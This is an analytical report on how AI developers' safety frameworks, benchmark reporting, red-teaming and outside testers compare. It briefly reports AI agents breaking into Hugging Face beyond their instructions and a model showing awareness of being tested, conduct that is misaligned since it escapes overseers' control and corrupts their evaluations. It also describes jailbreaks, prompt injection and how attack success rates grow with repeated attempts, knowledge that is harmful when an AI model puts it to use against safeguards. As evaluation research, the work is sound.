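|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
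| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out the model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. Cohere has the fewest, with four. A company can satisfy the three universal elements with fairly general statements.

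The list is biased towards the companies that published first. METR drew it up in August 2024 from what it then called the "key shared elements" of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, so these three were almost certain to have every element. An element that only the later companies shared would not appear in the table. The results for the nine later companies are therefore more informative, and they vary widely, from four elements at Cohere to all nine at Meta, Microsoft and G42.

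Developers' thresholds for the same risk also differ. The two scenarios behind Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, novices making a known weapon and experts making a new one, recur in the biological thresholds that METR quotes. OpenAI puts these on separate tiers, "High" and "Critical". Magic and G42 each describe both in a single threshold. Microsoft has four tiers and puts both scenarios in "High", reserving "Critical" for worse versions, such as a highly dangerous new threat. A model that helps experts design a new weapon could therefore be "High" at Microsoft and "Critical" at OpenAI. Meta also considers how far the AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, so help that an attacker could easily get elsewhere counts for less.

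The two studies differ somewhat on which companies have thresholds. METR includes xAI among the nine that do. Stelling and colleagues write that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. The entries in a yes-or-no table depend on how specific a statement must be for the analyst to count it.

Stelling and colleagues used a finer scale, scoring each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, then two others checked all the scores for consistency.

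Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues then calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

The peer ceiling can also serve as a rough test of how similar the companies are, although Stelling and colleagues don't use it this way. If all twelve companies had made the same commitments, each would score the same as the ceiling. The best company scores 20 points below it, which means that different companies are strong on different criteria. The gap is wider in risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The ceiling there is 75%, while Anthropic leads with 49% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, and OpenAI leads with 28%. Companies are closer together in that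 area partly because none of them does much. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and nearly all scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified.

These scores measure published promises, but a company may have good practices it hasn't published or may break its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The ranking also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. These problems affect the ranking more than they affect the wide gap between the ceiling and the individual scores.

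Agreement among the twelve overstates agreement in the industry because they are a selected group. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had not published a framework when SaferAI made its assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

### Named benchmarks in the AI Index

The main published count of named tests is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI. Its two tables show whether the developers of seven prominent models reported results on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. The capability benchmarks include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. The totals are as follows.

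| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

Developers reported results for 57% of the model-benchmark pairs in the capability table and 8% of those in the safety table. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two safety benchmarks. Grok 4.1 had no results in either table, so it is weak evidence about safety reporting in particular. Gemini 3 is better evidence, because Google DeepMind reported results on nearly every capability benchmark but on none of the safety benchmarks.

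Overlap is higher on capability benchmarks than on safety benchmarks. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each have results for eight of the nine capability benchmarks, so any two of them share at least seven, an overlap of at least 7/9, or about 0.78. On the safety list, GPT-5.2's only result was for StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported, so its overlap with Claude Opus 4.5 is zero. At most one safety benchmark can have been reported for two of the seven models.

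Stanford HAI cautions that developers are not necessarily ignoring safety. They run internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests, but rarely disclose the results on a common set of benchmarks. This is partly because some qualities, such as fairness, are hard to measure in a general way. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. Outside evaluators also concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics, so fewer public rankings would display a high safety score and developers have less to gain from one.

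The result also depends on which nine benchmarks are on the safety list, and a different nine might have produced a much higher one. The list includes BBQ, the bias test in Anthropic's cards, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which measure whether models comply with harmful requests. It also includes Toxic WildChat, drawn from real conversations; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. In MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, the model tries to manipulate a conversation partner. The list omits the VCT and LAB-Bench, two biology tests that appear in some form in all three system cards in Reed and colleagues' study.

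### Named tests in the system cards of 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, recorded the tests that developers described in four areas of dangerous capability and behaviour. It did this for one indicator in its comparison of AI companies, and it didn't start from a fixed list of tests. The table below condenses its entries for five developers' 2025 models. The letters show who controls each test: P is a public test, which anyone can obtain, whoever wrote it; S is a test that belongs to a supplier or outside partner, or that they made jointly with the developer; and I is an in-house test. Some of the labels are approximate, because the cards don't always give a test's source.

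| Area | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Meta (Llama 4) | xAI (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | VCT (S), long virology tasks (S), DNA-screening evasion (S), creative biology (S), computational biology (S), LAB-Bench (P) | VCT (S), long-form biorisk questions (S), tacit knowledge (S), LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA (P), TroubleshootingBench (I) | VCT (S), LAB-Bench (P), WMDP (P), expert questions (I) | Unnamed expert-designed tests | VCT, text only (S), WMDP (P), BioLP-Bench (P) |
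| Cyber | Cybench (P), CyberGym (P), Irregular's challenges (S), simulated networks with Carnegie Mellon (S) | Hacking challenges (I), simulated networks (I), outside assessment (S) | InterCode-CTF (P), Hack The Box (S), own challenges (I), key skills test (I) | Unnamed challenges | Cybench (P), WMDP (P) |
| AI research | SWE-bench Verified, hard subset (P), two research suites (I), staff survey (I) | SWE-bench Verified (P), SWE-Lancer (P), MLE-Bench (P), PaperBench (P), two tests from its own work (I) | RE-Bench (P) | None | None |
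| Alignment | Automated behaviour audits (I), study of the model's internals (I), outside replications (S) | AbstentionBench (P), several deception tests (I) | Stealth and situational awareness tests (I) | None | MASK (P), MakeMeSay (P) |

Developers' tests overlap most in biology. Four of the five developers used the VCT, three used LAB-Bench or part of it, and two used WMDP. If LAB-Bench counts as one test and Google DeepMind's unnamed questions are excluded, the overlap between pairs of these four developers ranges from 0.13 for Anthropic and xAI to 0.5 for Google DeepMind and xAI. The average of 0.27 is well above the zero overlap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the AI Index, but far below the figure of at least 0.78 for capability benchmarks.

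The overlap is smaller in the other areas. In cyber, Anthropic and xAI share Cybench. In AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI share SWE-bench Verified, though Anthropic used only its harder problems. In alignment, no two developers share a named test. The behaviours they test for also differ somewhat. Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini could act stealthily and understand its own situation, while xAI measured deception, flattery and persuasiveness.

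This pattern may reflect how old and clear the threat models are. A question about viral research has a correct answer that experts can check, and a company can reuse the question from model to model. There is less agreement on what a deceptive model would do, and a test for deception depends heavily on the situation the tester builds. Ownership is a less convincing explanation, because the most widely shared test in the table belongs to a supplier and several public tests have only one user.

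Developers can report a test under the same name but run different versions of it. xAI ran only the text part of the VCT, and OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended.

In the same comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of any of the four areas for two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. For a third, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, it found only a statement that the final safety tests used the released version of the model.

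### Running the tests and reporting the results

The study of three system cards by Reed and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of procedure and reporting. It uses their checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, STREAM, to which experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies contributed. The first version has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automatic ones. The criteria cover how the test relates to a threat, how it was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how its results compare with those of humans, and how the results were interpreted.

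For most of the tests, two analysts assessed the reporting separately, then settled their differences in a meeting with the third author. The companies' safety teams received the assessments and could object before they were final. The study left out red-teaming and trials with human participants because the checklist does not cover them.

Of the 23 criteria in the final count, 16 were met at least in part by some card's report on a test, and eight were met in full. No single report came close to meeting 16. Within one OpenAI card, the report on ProtocolQA met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while the report on long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best report met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. These counts include criteria met only in part. As with safety frameworks, most of the good practices are in use somewhere, but each developer uses its own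 selection.

None of the three cards met any of the other seven criteria. One of these criteria requires an example question, which Reed and colleagues think a company could supply in redacted form without much risk. The three cards were among the most detailed available, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey that covers benchmarks of all kinds. More than forty researchers built its database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, using leaderboards, common testing software and contributions from volunteers. They first had to decide which results belonged to the same test, the problem that arose earlier with LAB-Bench. They identify every score by five things: the family of benchmarks, any collection that combines several benchmarks, the individual benchmark, the section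 of that benchmark, and the scoring rule. Two scores are candidates for comparison only if all five match.

They then checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length and the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of results. Across 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that developers and outsiders had both reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6%.

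Missing settings matter because scores for the same model can differ between testers. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had scored a model on exactly the same measure, the results differed by more than 5%, the threshold that Reuel and colleagues chose. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

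When only one party reports a result on a safety benchmark, that party is seldom the developer. Results that come only from the developer make up 0.8% of the record for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, in which models carry out tasks with several steps. This fits the AI Index's nearly empty safety table. Public benchmarks for safety are mostly run by outsiders, after a model is released.

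The survey is better evidence about published scores in general than about safety testing. Its sources over-represent tests with leaderboards, and a long system card may contain settings that were never entered in the database. But Reed and colleagues, who read the cards directly, found a similar gap in what developers disclosed about their procedures. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is some evidence that the gap is real.

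### A trend or a snapshot

Most of this evidence covers only one point in time. The AI Index tables, the Future of Life Institute's entries and the STREAM comparison each describe one generation of models, and none includes a second observation made with the same method.

The studies that do have earlier editions are of limited help in tracking change. The latest edition of METR's framework comparison, dated 9 December 2025, makes the same remarks on the unusual approaches of NVIDIA, Cohere, xAI and Magic as the March 2025 edition (METR, 2025), so METR saw no reason to revise them in the nine months between. SaferAI also scored companies in 2024, but it considered all their public documents then, including system cards, and only their frameworks in its later study. The two sets of scores therefore can't be compared to see whether companies improved.

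Stanford HAI noted in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports that developers report capability benchmarks far more consistently than safety benchmarks. This is some evidence that the gap has persisted, but not that it has grown or shrunk. According to the 2026 report, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. When companies disclose less, the visible overlap in their tests can shrink even if they run the same tests as before. Reed and colleagues have the impression that system cards have grown more detailed over time, but they did not measure this.

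The two counts of named tests weakly suggest that reporting has declined. The Future of Life Institute's entries list results on WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay for Grok 4, WMDP for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is five uses of tests on the AI Index's safety list, across three models from three developers. The AI Index also found five uses, but across seven models, most of them newer, and none for Gemini 3 or Grok 4.1. xAI and Google DeepMind may have stopped reporting these tests, or Stanford HAI may have missed some results. A count of both generations by the same people would show which explanation is right.

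The evidence of change within one company is firmer. Anthropic reported the six biological tests in the table above for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The two lists share three of eight distinct tests, an overlap of about 0.38. SecureBio made or helped make all three. Anthropic dropped LAB-Bench, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also used in 2025. It added two tests of biological design that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had reported for the models in the table.

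OpenAI's cyber tests have changed too, and now include two that are not in the 2025 table. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report, gives its score on the ExploitGym benchmark as 48.5%, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. A variant of ExploitGym imitates the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and measures how often a model exceeds its instructions. GPT-6 Cyber did so in under 1% of trials, and its predecessor in about 5%.

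OpenAI also reported flaws that the model had found in real software. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. These findings are more direct evidence of a dangerous ability than a benchmark score, but they are harder to compare, because another developer can't repeat the test now that Mozilla has begun to fix the flaws.

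Anthropic is also adding tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that when the company announced the models in November, its head of research product management said it had tested them for longer, with more evaluation methods and some new kinds. If each developer adds tests that only it uses, the overlap in named tests will shrink even as developers' lists of risks grow more alike.

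## Red-teaming methods and the outside testers developers share

*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) points out that "red-teaming" can mean any procedure that might bring out harmful behaviour in a supposedly safe model, rather than one well-defined practice. Two developers can both report red-teaming when one asked a few chemists to question its model and the other had a program attack its model overnight.

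### Experts, programs and planted instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine human experts with automated attackers, but they give the experts different jobs. Anthropic had its chemists rate the help they could get from Mythos 5.1. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had its security experts give the model a hacking goal and supervise it, but barred them from offering ideas or steering its research. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

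Experts can also attack the safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The three exercises produced a set of ratings, a number of hours and a proof that the safeguards could fail, so their results can't be compared to rank the models.

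Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people can. For one test of Astra, OpenAI used attacker models to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and hacking. Astra refused more of them than its predecessors did, but the attackers had designed the prompts to beat those predecessors, and OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' lower scores are to be expected. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. In a harder test, automated attackers conversed with the model and adjusted their strategy to its replies.

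AI agents that browse the web or read email face another kind of attack, called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or document for the agent to obey. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted these instructions on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's two failure rates for Astra, 0.21% and 8.5%, can both be right because they come from different tests.

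The conditions vary widely even among tests of one company's models.

| Test | Attacker's effort | Production safeguards | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts (Astra) | Prompts written in advance against older models | Off | Share of attacks refused, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Jailbreaks over a conversation (Astra) | A program that adapts to the replies, with a budget of n attacks | Off | Share of cases in which the model resists all n attacks |
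| Automated prompt injection (Astra) | OpenAI's own attacker model | Not specified | Share of queries on which the model resists |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection (Astra) | 1,810 selected attacks, with 1, 10 or 15 attempts | On | Chance of at least one success |
| AISI's expert attack (GPT-5.5) | Human specialists | On | Whether a general way around the safeguards exists |

Testing with the safeguards off measures how well the model itself resists, so it overstates what an ordinary user could get from the product. Leaving them on is closer to real use, but a strong filter may then produce a good result even if the model itself resists poorly.

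Public bounties widen the pool of attackers further. In computer security, bounty programmes pay outside researchers according to the impact of the flaws they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar programmes as a supplement to formal testing of AI. A bounty may turn up attacks the developer never thought of, but it doesn't normally yield a success rate, because participants have no reason to record their failed attempts. An unclaimed prize is reassuring only if readers know how many people tried and for how long.

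### How the number of attempts changes the score

Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent of one another. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, an attacker's prospects improve quickly.

| Attempts | Chance that all fail | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 5% |
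| 10 | 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006 | 99% |

A developer could truthfully publish any of the three percentages as the attack success rate of the same model. Readers who saw only the published percentage could think the model was very safe or very unsafe, depending on which one the developer chose.

The formula oversimplifies the conversion between these rates, because some harmful requests are easier to get past a model than others. If an attack always worked on 5% of requests and never on the rest, its success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred. Real attacks fall between this case and the one the formula assumes, so a developer has to measure the rate at each number of attempts, as Gray Swan did.

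The formula still gives a rough sense of scale. If all of Gray Swan's scenarios were equally difficult, Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and its predecessor's 27.0% would mean about 2.1%. The scenarios surely differ in difficulty, so the true single-attempt averages are higher. If a rival developer reported 2% for one attempt on the same scenarios, Astra's 8.5% would make it look four times as vulnerable, though Astra might well be more robust.

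Repeated attempts matter in the same way when testers measure what a model can do. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra ten long hacking scenarios. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at least once in nine of them, with an average success rate of 59%. The first figure is more relevant to a criminal who can try repeatedly, and the average is more relevant to one who will be caught after the first failure.

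Effort also includes time and computing power. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its defences in place). OpenAI's experts watched Astra take control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, with up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants. The targets differed, and the two teams may not have meant the same thing by "hardened", so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from differences in effort. The disagreement matters because OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity refers specifically to hardened targets.

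### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of them Microsoft researchers, give the fullest criticism of these comparisons in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. In their view, a comparison is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They liken failing the first condition to running a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

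The paper's main example is a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, an older Meta model. The new method scored 89% and the established one 31%. But for each harmful request, the new method sampled 392 answers from the model under varying settings and kept the most promising, while the established method sampled one. Even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

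Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much of the effect repetition could produce by itself. They sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a very high temperature, which makes the answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an answer counts as a success), so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The finding may also not carry over to the much better defended models of 2026, although with any model, more attempts give more chances for at least one to succeed.

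Breaches of the second condition can come from the judge. The expected success rate depends on the true rate, α, and on two properties of the judge:

reported rate = (share of real successes it recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

A judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two equally safe models can still make one look much safer. Suppose attacks on both models succeed half the time. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the failures, so the reported success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of the successes and flags 16% of the failures, so the reported rate is 46%. Researchers found a similar problem when they tested Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Their judges often mistook its distinctive way of responding safely for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other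 models.

The requests used in the tests may also be flawed. In the comparison of 17 methods, the 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A high success rate on such a list mostly shows that the model answers ordinary questions.

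They recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose requests that really would be harmful to answer, and report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method. Their criticism does not apply to red-teaming that only looks for flaws. AISI needed just one universal jailbreak to show that GPT-5.5's safeguards could fail, and comparing GPT-5.5 with another model would not have made that finding more useful to OpenAI.

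Even one company's results can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models were scoring at or near the maximum. It also advises against directly comparing new scores with most of those in its earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed.

### Who tests for whom

Two developers' models are easier to compare when the same outsider tests both. The table below lists seven outside testers. Apollo Research is a company that specialises in testing for deception, and CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

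| Outside tester | Work on Anthropic's models | Work on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Analysed the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Apollo Research | – | Tested Astra's awareness of being tested |
| UK AISI | Ran simulated cyberattacks with Mythos Preview | Ran the same simulations with GPT-5.5; tested Astra before release |
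| CAISI | Pre-release tests | Pre-release tests |
| SecureBio | Supplies the VCT and other biology tests | Supplies the VCT; assessed Astra before release |
| Irregular | Partner for cyber tests | Ran three sets of hacking tests on Astra |
| Gray Swan | – | Ran prompt-injection tests on Astra |

Five of the seven testers have worked on both companies' models. A tester with a dash for a company may still have worked with it, because many contracts are confidential. Forkast reports Apollo's finding that Astra showed signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* identifies Irregular as the partner in Anthropic cyber tests that went wrong after a misunderstanding about internet access.

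Far fewer outside testers are known to work with other developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments but does not usually name the assessors. They describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent in using outside testers, and they know of no third-party testing of Chinese models before release.

When two developers use the same outside tester, their practices can become more alike even if neither looks at what the other does. Tasks are expensive to build, so the tester has good reason to offer the same ones to its next customer. Its staff also bring the same habits of prompting and grading to each job. Once the tester has results for several models, it has a reason to keep its procedure fixed so that new scores remain comparable with old ones.

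The VCT is an example. In 2025, OpenAI ran it on o3 in the easier format, while Anthropic used the harder one that SecureBio came to recommend. OpenAI used the harder format for Astra, citing SecureBio's preferred settings. Advice from SecureBio, which supplied the test to both companies, is a better-documented explanation for the change than OpenAI copying Anthropic, though someone who read only the two companies' cards might infer copying.

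The supplier has limited influence over how developers interpret and score its test. OpenAI compares Astra's VCT score with 31%, roughly the level reached by the best fifth of human experts, whereas Anthropic has used the experts' average of 22.1%. Scoring also differs, even between OpenAI and SecureBio, and one system card gives three scores for Astra. OpenAI reports 55.78% if refusals count as wrong and 63.11% if they count as right. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the model, left out the questions it refused, and got 57.8%.

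Government testers can give different companies' models the same tests, regardless of which tests the companies would have chosen, though the companies still decide whether to let them test. AISI, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same attacks in its simulated networks.

### The testers' dependence on developers

Outside testers get their money from philanthropy and from the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that it gets access to unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR acknowledged that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its projects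 had close personal relationships with such staff.

Commercial testers can have larger conflicts of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a separate business relationship. The press releases did not address this, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. The classic warning about such conflicts is from accounting, where the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for audits, and the auditor missed a fraud that destroyed Enron.

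Developers choose whether to give outside testers access to their models, and they set the terms. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, "You have to stay on their good side." Some testers share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes update a model during an assessment, which invalidates the earlier results.

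Time is the easiest of these constraints to document. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, and SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, but it got only four. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted. AISI ran out of time for some of its tests of whether people could monitor Astra's behaviour when it works as an agent. OpenAI reported this in its own system card, which makes it stronger evidence than a tester's complaint to a journalist. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

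In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people do this work at specialised non-profits and government institutes. They estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo between 15 and 20. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Two developers releasing models in the same week may be competing for the same few biologists.

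Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients wanted a harder version of a well-known cyber test that would have models exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000. One developer dismissed the cost and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

Contracts also settle what testers may publish, and outsiders rarely see the terms. A tester with fewer customers may find it hard to copy SecureBio's ban on redacting unfavourable findings. Readers can check OpenAI's summary of Irregular's tests against Irregular's own report. Both say that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's largest set, up from 34 for its predecessor, and that no fully hardened target was compromised. Only Irregular's report gives the success rates by difficulty,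 a useful detail that doesn't change the conclusion. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones, which suggests that the grading by predicted difficulty is unreliable.

Developers have good reasons for some of their restrictions, such as keeping details from attackers and preventing test questions from leaking. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are expanding their work with outside testers. Irregular publicly thanked OpenAI for allowing it to evaluate in depth. OpenAI also gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra, which Brundage and colleagues consider more than ordinary access. Although access was unusually good, the model's testers had very little time to use it.

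Close ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise to do the work will probably have met company staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks testers will get better terms only if the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the testers instead, but they don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on which would work. Many in Brundage's group work for testing or auditing organisations, which would gain from greater demand, but their account of short deadlines matches what OpenAI and SecureBio disclosed about Astra.

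### Audit Cards

Readers can't judge how much a test result is worth without knowing the conditions behind it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report should include a standard set of facts, either in a separate document or as part of a system card. An audit card covers six things:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
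- what they evaluated, and when the findings will be out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how the developer chose them and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Throughout the card, the evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers, to see how far they fell short. A report got 0 for leaving a topic out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only three reports, all written by developers, scored above 0 on selection and payment. The seven reports from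 Apollo, METR and government institutes all got 0 on that topic.

These scores measure only disclosure, not the quality of the testing. An evaluator who reported that nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would get full marks for review. The sample also predates AEF-1, which includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's note about its four days and METR's about its shared building give the kind of information that the 2023 to 2025 reports lacked, so some testers now disclose more.

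An audit card would not by itself make attack success rates comparable. Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to the technical literature on each kind of test for details of method, so a completed card could still omit the number of attempts or the judge's error rates. Recommendations like Chouldechova and colleagues' would have to cover those. What the card discloses would also depend on the contract between tester and developer. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive information, and if the contract lets the developer decide what is sensitive, the developer could still keep the fee or the length of the test from the public.

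## How particular tests passed from one developer to another

Dated system cards make it possible to trace a test from one company to the next. Two reports from 2026 are especially useful because their developers chose tests after others had published theirs. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, is far more detailed than Meta's account of Llama 4 a year earlier, which named no tests of dangerous capabilities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* appeared in November with the company's first open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

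| Test | Maker | Developers that had reported it, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | SecureBio | OpenAI, April 2025; Anthropic, May 2025; Google DeepMind, June 2025; xAI, August 2025; Meta, April 2026; Reflection AI, November 2026 |
| LAB-Bench (parts of it) | FutureHouse | OpenAI, April 2025; Anthropic, May 2025; Google DeepMind, June 2025; xAI and Meta, April 2026 |
| Cybench | Academic researchers | Anthropic and xAI, 2025; Meta, April 2026 |
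| MakeMeSay | OpenAI | OpenAI, December 2024; xAI, August 2025 |
| Automated auditing agent, later Petri | Anthropic | Anthropic, May 2025; xAI, April 2026; Reflection AI, November 2026 |
| StrongREJECT | Academic researchers | OpenAI, December 2025; Meta, April 2026 (modified) |

Each developer had reported the test by the date shown. It may have used the test earlier or reported it in an older card, so the table is a rough guide to which developer came first.

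### The Virology Capabilities Test

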